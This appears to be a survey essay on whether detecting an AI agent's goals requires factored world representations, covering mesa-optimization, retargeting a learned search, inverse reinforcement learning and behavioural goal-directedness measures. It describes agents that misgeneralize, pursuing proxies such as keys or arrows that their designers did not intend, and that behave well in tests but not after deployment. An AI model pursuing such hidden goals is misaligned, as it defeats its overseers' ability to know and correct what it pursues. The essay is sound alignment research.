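# Does detecting goals in AI agents depend on factored representations of the world?

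## What it means to find a goal, and what a factored state is

Goal detection is the attempt to work out what an AI agent pursues from its behavior or its internal processes. It matters for AI safety because an agent can behave well in tests for reasons that no longer apply after the tests. Many detection methods assume that the agent represents the world as a set of separate variables and that its goal concerns one or a few of them.

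An agent is on a grid of squares with a key, a locked door and an exit behind the door. It takes the key, opens the door and walks to the exit. An observer can't identify its goal from the opening moves alone, because an agent that pursued keys for their own sake would have made the same ones. The exit is the obvious guess, and it is what designers usually reward. In the grid of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), for example, the agent earns reward only for reaching the final square, and nothing for the key or the door.

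Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put the language model GPT-OSS-20B in such a grid. With the door in place, the agent reached the exit in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could be a weak second goal or a habit with no aim behind it, and the percentages fit both.

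This puzzle predates language agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned it nothing. Whether a run can reveal that an agent values keys depends on the maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classes most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately "non-distinguishing", because an agent that also valued keys would still end up opening chests. Most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish such an agent from one that values only chests, because it would make long detours for keys.

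### Goals, plans, policies and world models

A goal is the outcome or criterion by which an agent selects its actions, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads to it. *PDSketch* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) defines a planning problem in the usual way, as a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the next state for each state and action, and a goal, which is a test that any state passes or fails. A plan succeeds if the last state it reaches passes the test. This definition doesn't require states to be made up of variables, because a yes-or-no test can apply to states in any format.

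Search is a process that takes a goal or problem and returns a plan. It can rule out many options at once instead of scoring each one, as when a route planner eliminates half a map. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an agent can follow one without searching. Even an agent with a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input, may do no planning. *Searching for Goals*, a study of a small agent in a toy world, concludes roughly that the agent had "goal-conditioned reflexes" that the experimenter could at least partly redirect, but no redirectable reasoning over long stretches of time.

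A value function gives the total future reward to expect from each state under a given policy. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines it by a recursion which, without the term for action costs, is

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

Here π is the policy, R(s) is the reward in state s, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. Suppose reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, γ is 0.9, and moves never fail. If the agent has the key and is three steps from the exit, the value of its state is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it is on the same square without the key, and the key is six steps away, it needs 15 steps to fetch the key and return to the exit, so the value drops to 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The value depends heavily on whether the agent has the key, even though the key itself gives no reward.

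Broadly defined, a world model is anything in an agent that lets it predict the results of its actions, whatever the format. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) separates explicit world models, which simulate future steps, from implicit ones, which hold knowledge in the network's representations and have no simulator. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) instead say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal state to a simplified state of the world. They leave aside the effects of actions. A lookup table that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe has a very crude world model under the broad definition but none under theirs. The broad definition suits a question about format better because it does not assume that knowledge comes in a readable form.

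### Detection from behaviour and detection from the inside

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, divide the field into behavioural and mechanistic approaches. A behavioural method compares the agent's choices with those a candidate goal would produce. The definition they examine most closely, from MacDermott and colleagues, counts a decision as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that goal.

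Mechanistic methods examine the network itself, mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. Arghal and colleagues, for example, train a probe to predict from activations and a square's coordinates whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. An intervention changes the activations or weights to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Interventions are needed because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues add another check. If an equally simple function could read the same quantity straight from the input, the network did not learn it. This check matters for a language agent whose prompt already contains the whole map.

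Both approaches face the problem of how finely to specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could tell a goal with certain conditions from one with the same conditions plus one more. In the grid, the two goals might be "reach the exit" and "reach the exit holding the key". If the door opens only to an agent with the key, and the agent never puts the key down, every successful run satisfies both goals. The observer has to change the grid to tell them apart.

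### Atomic and factored states

An atomic state describes a complete situation with a single label that has no internal parts. A factored state describes the situation with the values of several separate variables. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that uses "flat" to mean atomic, has a running example of an office robot whose world is described by six variables. The robot's location and the lab's tidiness take five values each, and the other four variables, such as whether the robot has coffee, are true or false. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. An example in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2020) has five variables with a total of 19 values, which combine to make 600 states.

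The gap widens quickly as variables are added. Twenty on/off variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 atomic states. Suppose the goal is "variable 7 is on". In the factored description, checking this goal takes one test, and the other nineteen variables are irrelevant. Planning software states goals this way. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) defines a goal as a partial variable assignment, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest open. The atomic description has no variable 7 to test, so the goal becomes a list of 524,288 labels, half of all the states, and the labels don't show what those states have in common.

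The goal "an even number of variables are on" also covers exactly 524,288 states. Someone who has only the state labels would see no difference in kind between it and the goal about variable 7. In the factored description, the goal about variable 7 depends on one variable while this one depends on all twenty, so factoring shortens the description of some goals but not others.

A factored state also narrows the set of goals an observer has to choose among, which helps when evidence is limited. With twenty on/off variables, only 40 goals fix a single variable. There are 3²⁰ partial assignments of any length, about 3.5 billion, because each variable can be on, off or unmentioned. The same variables give 1,048,576 atomic states, and the number of possible sets of those states is 2 to the power of 1,048,576, which has 315,653 digits.

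The same states can be factored in more than one way, and whether a goal is simple depends on which variables the observer uses. If we replace variable 7 with a new variable that is on exactly when variables 7 and 3 differ, we still have twenty variables and lose no information. But "variable 7 is on" becomes "variable 3 and the new variable differ", which takes two variables to check.

### Two senses of "distributed"

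People often describe the knowledge in neural networks as "distributed", but the word covers two quite different situations. The label alone therefore doesn't show that talk of variables cannot apply to these networks.

In a distributed representation, many neurons carry each piece of information. No single neuron stands for the key, and every neuron helps represent the key, door and position. Such a representation can still be completely factored, because each variable can have its own direction or subspace (a set of directions) in the space of activations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between joint and factored representations exactly for networks that predict sequences from several hidden processes. A joint representation tracks every combination of hidden states, while a factored one gives each process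 a subspace at right angles to the rest. For five processes with three dimensions each, the joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks settled at about 10.

However, factoring loses information unless the processes are independent of each other given what the network has observed. For example, an agent might not know whether it picked up the key and opened the door, but know that it did both or neither. Separate subspaces for the two facts can each record a probability of one half, but they cannot record that the facts are either both true or both false.

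In the other situation, knowledge consists of task-specific rules. A grid agent might have one rule for fetching keys in small rooms, another for fetching keys in corridors, and another for what to do at a door. Each rule responds to something about the key, but none uses a shared record of whether the agent has it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a related condition, called fractured representation, in which the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces and the network uses different pieces in different contexts. Its example is a network that does arithmetic with one module for calculus and another for physics, so a better method of arithmetic learned for calculus would not help with physics. The paper calls the opposite ideal a unified factored representation.

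The difference has a practical effect on goal detection. If the key has its own subspace, even one that involves many neurons, a single edit can change whether the agent acts as though it holds the key, whichever square it is on. If the agent uses separate rules instead, editing one leaves the others unchanged, and there may be no single thing inside the agent that corresponds to "key".

### Three places where variables enter

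Variables can belong to the observer's description, the environment or the agent's internals. People often switch between these three kinds when they argue about goal detection.

The observer chooses how to describe the world. For example, an observer might describe a grid of 25 squares by the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open, which gives 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 states on paper. Candidate goals and the labels for training probes both come from this description. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and say that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it.

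Whether an environment factors depends on how it changes. In Mao and colleagues' example, when a robot moves a block into a container, the block's position and wetness may change, but its colour and the other blocks do not. For the office robot in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a full table of transition probabilities for one action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Because the variables change independently under that action, 66 numbers are enough to specify the same probabilities, whether or not any agent uses this shorter description.

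The textbook section *Agent Design Space* distinguishes an agent's belief state from the state of its environment, using a thermostat as an example. The thermostat is either off or heating, and the room is cold, comfortable or hot, which gives six combinations. The thermostat keeps track only of whether the heating is on, even though an observer would naturally say that its goal is a comfortable room.

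Confusing factoring in the environment, in the observer's description and in the agent makes the question look easier than it is, because a factored goal can explain behaviour perfectly even when nothing in the agent is factored. Suppose an agent has learned the 100-state grid as a table that lists the best move for each state. The environment and the observer's description are both factored, and the goal "be at the exit" predicts every move, but the table has no separate entry for the exit or the key.

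Probes can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a network has a fully atomic code, with one neuron for each of the 100 states. A linear probe for "key held" can still be right every time by giving a weight of one to the 50 neurons for states with the key and zero to the rest. An experimenter can detect this by training the probe on some squares and testing it on others, whose neurons never fired during training. Interventions also reveal the atomic code, because making the network represent the key as held takes a different edit for each state.

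Researchers can also mistake a missing label for a missing goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A probe for "cheese" might find nothing beyond what "yellow" explains. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, searching for yellow still leads the mouse to cheese, so its goal depends partly on the environment.

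### A strong and a weak form of the question

The strong form of the claim is that goal detection requires a complete factored world model inside the agent. In the twenty-variable world, the agent would have to represent all twenty variables separately. The weak form requires this only for the variables that the goal concerns. If the goal concerns only variable 7, that variable must be separable from the rest, but the agent could lump the other nineteen into a single label with 524,288 possible values. For the goal about an even number of variables, the two forms have the same requirement because the goal depends on all twenty.

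How much the weak form requires also depends on what the observer wants to do. Finding where an agent represents the exit may be enough to recognise that the agent is heading there, but predicting its route also requires finding where it represents the key and the door.

On one view, a goal points to something in the agent's world model, so an engineer with good enough tools could find the right concept and aim the agent's search at it (for example, Wentworth 2022, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*). On a second view, an agent's choices across enough different situations reveal both its goal and what it knows about the world, however it stores that knowledge. On a third view, there may be no single goal or world model to find, because the agent's competence may consist of many partly separate rules that resemble the pursuit of one goal only in familiar conditions.

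## The view that a goal points to a variable in the agent's world model

The case for this view begins with a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, whether a system has a goal depends on its internal structure. The person who designed a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without running any search.

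The paper distinguishes a trained system's "mesa-objective", which the system uses in its own search, from its "behavioral objective", which a perfect analysis of its behavior would recover. Any object has a behavioral objective, even a brick, but at worst it is a function that gives 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to everything else, which is useless to know. The mesa-objective is more informative because the system computes its behavior from it, and so should keep following it in unfamiliar situations.

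In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of training an agent on mazes that all have a green arrow at the end. An agent that seeks the end of the maze and one that seeks the arrow behave identically in training. They behave differently only in a maze with the arrow somewhere else, and by then the agent may already be in use. An engineer who could read the agent's objective could tell which of the two it was without waiting for such a maze.

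The definition does not require factored states. One of the paper's examples is TreeQN, an agent with a built-in tree search over a learned representation of states. It would count as an optimizer whether or not that representation split into separate variables such as position and key. A search over atomic states would also count, but a table that lists the best move for each state would not, because it does not search. The need for variables comes from two further claims, one about what goals concern and one about what makes search feasible for an agent.

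### Goals about things the agent cannot observe

The main argument that goals concern variables comes from *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Suppose a person wants strangers to be happy. This goal can't be a function of what the person observes, because then a forced smile would satisfy it, and the person will never see most strangers. It can't be a function of complete physical states of the world either, since people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. Wentworth concludes that human goals are functions of latent variables, which are quantities in a person's world model that the person infers rather than observes directly. Examples include trees, cars and other people's happiness.

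This view has the awkward result that a goal may concern something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. The variable may also have no counterpart in anyone else's world model, so an observer could find the variable an agent's goal points to and still not know what it means. A probe wouldn't help, because the observer would have no correct labels to train it on.

The argument is convincing about what goals concern but less informative about how agents store them. As a simple stand-in for a human, Wentworth assumes a world model that consists of variables linked by cause and effect. He then works out what follows, without trying to prove that an agent must have such a model.

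Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, poses an open problem. He wants a theorem showing that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Proving only that the system behaves as if it contained them would not be enough.

The search process must be a module that handles a fairly broad range of goals and exchanges information with the rest of the system only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns. The world model is a second module, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search. Wentworth doesn't specify the form of these queries, but expects the goal to contain pointers into the world model, for example as "goals expressed over latent variables".

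He also requires any solution to cope with exponentially many states. An atomic list of states soon becomes impossible to store, because 300 on/off variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent in a world of that size needs some kind of compression, and separate variables are one kind. Alex Flint pointed out in the comments that the separation between modules isn't guaranteed either, giving the example of an agent that plans well but never stores an overall world model.

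### What each step of retargeting needs

Retargeting is the most direct use of this picture. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* makes two assumptions. The first is that the AI ends up with an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to pursue. This is a version of the "natural abstraction hypothesis", which holds that different minds trained in the same environment converge on roughly the same concepts. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search. If both hold, engineers could find the concept and the search, then make the concept the search's goal.

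Suppose the agent in the grid with the key and door has learned to pursue keys, and an engineer wants it to pursue the exit. The engineer only needs to be able to isolate the concept of the exit, so the agent's records of the key, the door and its own position could stay jumbled together. Even an atomic code might be enough in a small world. If the grid has 100 states, the agent is on the exit square in only four of them, and the engineer could list those four. Listing all such states would be impractical in the twenty-variable world.

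Wentworth expects that in practice this step will be more like writing the target in the AI's internal language than like picking a concept from a list. Writing the target requires more factoring, because to write "reach the exit holding the key", the engineer needs separate representations of the exit and the key and a known way to combine them.

The agent might also not represent the distinction that the engineer is looking for. Hubinger and colleagues describe training in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light behave identically during this training. If an agent represents the button and the lamp separately, the engineer can check which one its goal points to. But training never rewards the agent for telling the two goals apart, so it might have a single representation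 for both. In that case, no interpretability tool could determine which of the two it wants, because the agent doesn't distinguish them.

To find the search process, an engineer only has to draw a boundary around the part that takes in goals and returns plans. The format of the states inside doesn't matter. An engineer can draw this boundary even in a program that explores 100 atomic states until it reaches a chosen one.

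The last step needs a separable goal input, and the new goal has to be in a format that the input accepts. If the input takes only one atomic state at a time, the engineer can't enter "the exit, with or without the key" as a single goal. The engineer also has to know what the search does with its input. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described a program with a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of a path through a maze, and a function called "my_maximizer", which minimizes that variable. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who went by the function's name would expect the longest. If an engineer wrote "exit" into the input of a search that minimizes in this way, the agent would avoid the exit.

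Hubinger and colleagues also describe two ways in which training could align an agent's objective with the one its designers reward. Training might adjust the content of the agent's objective until it matches. Or the agent might first learn about the rewarded objective as a fact about the world, after which training changes the agent's own objective to "point to" that information. An engineer could then retarget the agent by moving the pointer. If training instead adjusts the objective's content directly, the goal has its own copy of that content, and an engineer who knew every variable in the world model might still have to decode the goal separately.

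Engineers could avoid having to find the search process by writing it themselves. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a hand-written search over sequences of actions, combined with a learned world model and a utility function that scores sequences of the model's latent states. The search can score those states whether or not they are factored. But the utility function is supposed to come from the world model's representation of a human operator. The post leaves open how to find the operator, or any other agent, inside a neural network, so the proposal still needs a separable part, now in the world model rather than the search.

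Wentworth says that even successful retargeting leaves open which target to choose. He also expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still forming, so that a misaligned AI doesn't emerge first. Retargeting is still the final step of the plan discussed under *The Plan 2025 Update*, where one commenter objects that many of the concepts humans care about may not be natural ones for an AI.

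### Why a general search needs constraints it can drop

Retargeting is useful only if the same search can serve many goals without too much computation. Trying every plan is impractical even in small worlds, because with four possible moves at each step, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences of 12 moves.

In *What's General-Purpose Search?* (2022), Wentworth writes that many people who doubted retargeting had this kind of generate-and-test method in mind. He thinks humans plan differently. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store sees that their calendar is tight and that there are many stores, so they choose a time first and leave the location for later. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans at once, so the planner never has to imagine most of them.

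A search still needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to direct it. Wentworth argues that it can generate them by relaxation, which means dropping a constraint, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution as a guide to the original problem.

One example is a grid with five columns and five rows, where (1, 3) means column 1, row 3. A wall fills column 3 except for its top square, (3, 5), which has a locked door. The agent starts at (1, 3), the key is at (1, 1), and the exit is at (5, 3). The agent can move only to a neighboring square. It cannot enter the wall, and it needs the key to enter the door square. The shortest plan takes two moves to the key, six to the door and four to the exit, for a total of 12.

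If we drop the rule about the lock, the agent can go straight to the door in four moves and then to the exit in four more, which makes eight. If we drop the wall as well, it can walk directly across in four. With both rules gone, the number of moves from any square (x, y) is the Manhattan distance to the goal:

h = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|

This estimate is never too high, because removing rules can't make the shortest route longer. The standard algorithm A* adds the estimate to the number of moves already made and extends the partial route with the lowest total first. This always finds a shortest route, usually without exploring all the others. If the exit moves to (5, 1), the same formula gives 4 + 2 = 6, so the agent doesn't have to relearn anything.

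Now suppose the agent has only atomic states. It can stand on 21 squares, with or without the key, so it has 42 labels and a list of which labels can follow which. It can't drop the rule about the lock, because that rule isn't written anywhere. The rule appears only as two missing transitions, one from each side of the door to the door square without the key. About 1,600 other pairs of labels also have no transition between them, and nothing in the labels distinguishes the two that involve the lock. Adding any transition would still give an estimate that is never too high, but the agent can't tell which additions would make the problem easier. It also can't calculate the Manhattan distance, because its labels contain no row or column numbers.

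Heuristics are still possible with atomic states. A program could store the distance from every state to a few landmarks and use those to estimate other distances. But it would first have to work through the whole list of states, which is impractical in a large world. So relaxation is a good reason to expect separable constraints in an agent that handles many new problems with little computation, but a much weaker reason if the agent handles only a few.

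It also doesn't require complete factoring. To make the estimates above, the agent must be able to ignore the lock without ignoring the wall, but the agent doesn't need a separate variable for anything that never limits its plans, such as the color of the door. This requires more factoring than the weak form of the claim, which concerns only the goal's own variables, but less than the strong form.

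In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang doubts that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because an agent would already need some sense of how problems naturally divide. The grid example supports his doubt, since dropping the lock was easy because the description already listed walls, locks and keys as separate items. An agent would therefore have to learn its factoring some way other than relaxation.

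### Heuristics that serve only one goal

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made the best-known objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. An AI that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't pick the best of 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then whatever process proposed those plans has already done most of the selection. Changing the criterion for the final choice may have little effect. If a grid agent's proposals are all routes to keys, an engineer who changes its goal to the exit will get the route to a key that ends nearest the exit.

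Shah applied the same point to A*, arguing that an engineer would have to change the heuristic along with the goal. He expected the heuristics of powerful systems to be extremely specific to both goal and setting. Wentworth replied that relaxing a problem produces heuristics automatically, and that these tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. This second claim holds in the grid example as long as the new goal is another square.

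Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized methods for judging who is likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, its judgments about winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. That goal is trivial, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, but the point holds for a goal such as keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40. Stockfish could still use its knowledge of the legal moves and its general method of looking ahead, but it would do much worse than a program built for that goal.

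Whether heuristics carry over depends on how different the new goal is. Moving the exit changes one input to a distance formula, but a chess program given a goal other than winning loses most of what makes it strong. Retargeting an AI from its training objective to something like "what the user intends" could be closer to the chess case, but the exchange leaves that unresolved.

Shah also asked why a system with only one final goal would keep that goal separate from its search, since training could build the goal into every heuristic and save computation. Wentworth answered that a good search works recursively, breaking a problem into subproblems and calling itself on each, so it needs an input for goals even if the final goal never changes. In the grid, the agent might call the same search to reach the key, then the door, then the exit. The engineer would retarget only the outermost call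 and let the search set its own subgoals.

This is Wentworth's strongest reply, and Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly be built this way. He saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on such a system, though he was unsure where its concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to what they were trained on, with search playing a minor role.

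However, recursion only creates training pressure for the input to accept the kinds of subgoal that the agent actually uses, which limits how much it helps with detection. If these subgoals are all squares, an engineer could send the agent to any square but might have no way to enter "never pick up the key".

### Whether training produces a search at all

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument for expecting search is that it is compact. A list of every turn in one long maze can take more space than a program that solves any maze. If training favors short descriptions, it might produce the general program even when it uses only one maze.

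They also model the effect of variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits to every situation, and the rest goes into ready-made heuristics, which it has to divide among N situations that each need a different policy. The best amount of search is the x that maximizes

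(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build. With five situations, heuristics alone provide 200 bits for each, while using all of P for search provides only 100. With 100 situations, heuristics provide 10 bits for each and search still provides 100. The paper describes this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why a varied environment would favor search.

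The model limits x but otherwise ignores the computation needed to run the search. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that the case fails for this reason. The shortest program for a task is often very slow. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Modern training adjusts the parameters of a network that has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each output, rather than looking for short programs. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves predicted that penalizing running time would work against search.

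Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn. After reading Wentworth's argument about relaxation, he moved substantially towards expecting searches similar to A*, but he still rejected the argument from compactness. As the theoretical debate roughly stands, relaxation makes search more efficient, but experiments are needed to determine how often it becomes efficient enough.

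Vendrov and Wentworth also use the word "search" differently. Vendrov counts a process as search only if it evaluates several candidates before choosing one. Wentworth counts any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan. Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves sets of linear equations by direct calculation, illustrates the difference. It never considers a wrong answer, so Vendrov doesn't call it search. Yet it can solve a different problem if someone changes the numbers on the right-hand side of the equations. A system can evidently have a replaceable goal without comparing candidates, so evidence against Vendrov's kind of search isn't evidence against a separable goal input.

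*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) adds reasons for doubt that are specific to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a search can take in a single prediction. The layers also don't share weights, so if a search needs to evaluate options in several layers, the network has to learn the evaluation separately for each. An engineer might then have to change the goal in several places. But a model that writes out its reasoning can use each result as input to the next step, so some of its search may take place in the text.

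### Recognizing a search

Even if a network does search, researchers may not recognize it. NicholasKees and janus point out that a search can work on constraints instead of whole plans. A chess network might look for threats that any good plan must answer, so a tool designed to find stored sequences of moves would miss the search. They also note that nobody knows what form the goal of a learned search would take. The goal is a location in A* and a function that evaluates positions in the tree search used by many game programs. A learned search might use several formats, with different ones for its subgoals.

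Broadening the definition of search doesn't solve this. Generate-and-test keeps a pool of candidates, gradient descent keeps one and adjusts it, and binary search starts with every option and discards half of the remaining options at each step. A definition that covers all three gives researchers very little to look for in a network. Such a definition may also cover processes that have no overall goal, in which case finding the search would not reveal what the agent pursues.

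Probes and interventions may not be able to isolate a single variable in an agent's world model. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study that used linear probes to predict concepts such as king safety from the internal activations of AlphaZero, a chess-playing network. The probe for king safety might have picked up something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. An intervention could test this, but it is unclear what it would mean to make the network treat the king as safe while leaving everything related to king safety unchanged. If the agent doesn't represent the variable separately, there may be no way to change it without changing others.

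### Finding a goal without changing it

Most of these objections concern changing a goal, which is harder than finding one. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal suggested that engineers who could read a search's target, but not efficiently replace it, could restart training and steer it towards a better target. Specialized heuristics are much less of an obstacle to this plan than to replacing the goal directly. They may even help identify the goal, because a program that wasn't trying to win would be unlikely to contain endgame tables like Stockfish's.

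The view is most credible for agents that solve a wide range of new problems by general search. Such an agent benefits from keeping its goal input separate and from representing constraints so that it can drop one and keep the rest. This much factoring makes its goal readable in principle, but it is far less than a complete factored world model.

The view is much less useful for other agents. Hubinger guessed in the AXRP interview that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics with no coherent internal objective, although it was clearly good at winning. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. If search isn't necessary, an engineer could inspect an agent and correctly conclude that it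 has no goal input, even though it reliably steers towards one outcome.

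## The view that goals and world knowledge can be inferred from behaviour

We can learn a lot about an agent by watching it cross many grids, with the key, door and exit in new places each time. On the behavioural view, such observations alone can be enough to infer the agent's goal and, if it is good at enough tasks, what it knows about its world, however it stores that knowledge.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. He held that we can attribute goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. If assuming that the grid agent wants to reach the exit lets an observer predict its route through a new grid, that is enough for Dennett to attribute the goal to it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such attributions describe a property of the agent itself.

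The technical counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a policy and a description of the environment and looks for a reward function that would explain the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. The usual version of the inverse method assumes that the agent is "noisily rational", meaning it can make any mistake but is less likely to make those that lose more reward. A related method recovers a reward from values stored inside the agent.

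### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning returns some goal for any agent, even one that moves at random, so an observer also needs to know how well the goal fits the agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's criterion into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The observer starts with the agent's policy π and a candidate utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. The resulting policies are models of an agent that pursues U with different degrees of competence, and they assume as little else as possible. The observer then takes the model that best predicts the agent's actual choices and compares it with uniform guessing:

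MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | x) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π′ is a model policy, and the maximum is over all of these models. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, d is the action it takes, x is the information it has at the time, and k is the number of available actions. E averages over what happens when the agent follows its own policy.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best model also gives a probability of 80% to that move. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores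 0.

This calculation does not refer to the inside of the mouse. A grid agent that consists only of a table with the best move for each of 100 states would get the same score as an agent that plans its route and makes the same moves. The variables are all in the observer's model, which needs at least one for the agent's decision and one for whatever the goal concerns.

Even the observer can treat the state as atomic, by letting U be any function of the complete state, but separate variables make it much easier to infer the goal. If the observer suspects that the goal concerns variable 7 in the twenty-variable world, it has effectively only three utility functions to try, because the agent can prefer "on", prefer "off" or be indifferent. Without such a restriction, the observer has to consider every way of assigning utilities to 1,048,576 states.

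The score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the chosen variables are the agent's own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model against the text it produces would therefore not be very insightful. An agent may also get a low score because it pursues something the observer didn't measure. They conclude that MEG measures how much evidence of goals a set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goals.

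It also can't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the final outcome. This is convenient because an agent directed at next week's outcome must also appear directed at tomorrow's, so the observer doesn't have to wait. But a high score for an intermediate state therefore doesn't show that the agent values that state for its own sake, which was the original puzzle about keys.

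In their experiments, an agent crosses a windy 4-by-10 grid towards a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those squares. An observer who trusted the best fit would have attributed a narrower goal to the agent than the one it was optimal for.

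### Testing whether a system would adapt

Behaviour can also suit a goal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example to motivate a different test, which defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

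In their own example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, and gives it enough trials to notice. Choosing left is now the better way to end up on the right. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choice evidently depended on where the choice would take it.

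The method represents such experiments in a causal graph with ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these also has a "mechanism" variable, which stands for the rule that determines it, such as how slippery the ice is. An algorithm changes each mechanism, records which others change in response, and uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the utilities those decisions serve. All these variables are in the modeller's graph, where the inside of the mouse appears only as a single mechanism, its decision rule. The method doesn't analyse how that rule works.

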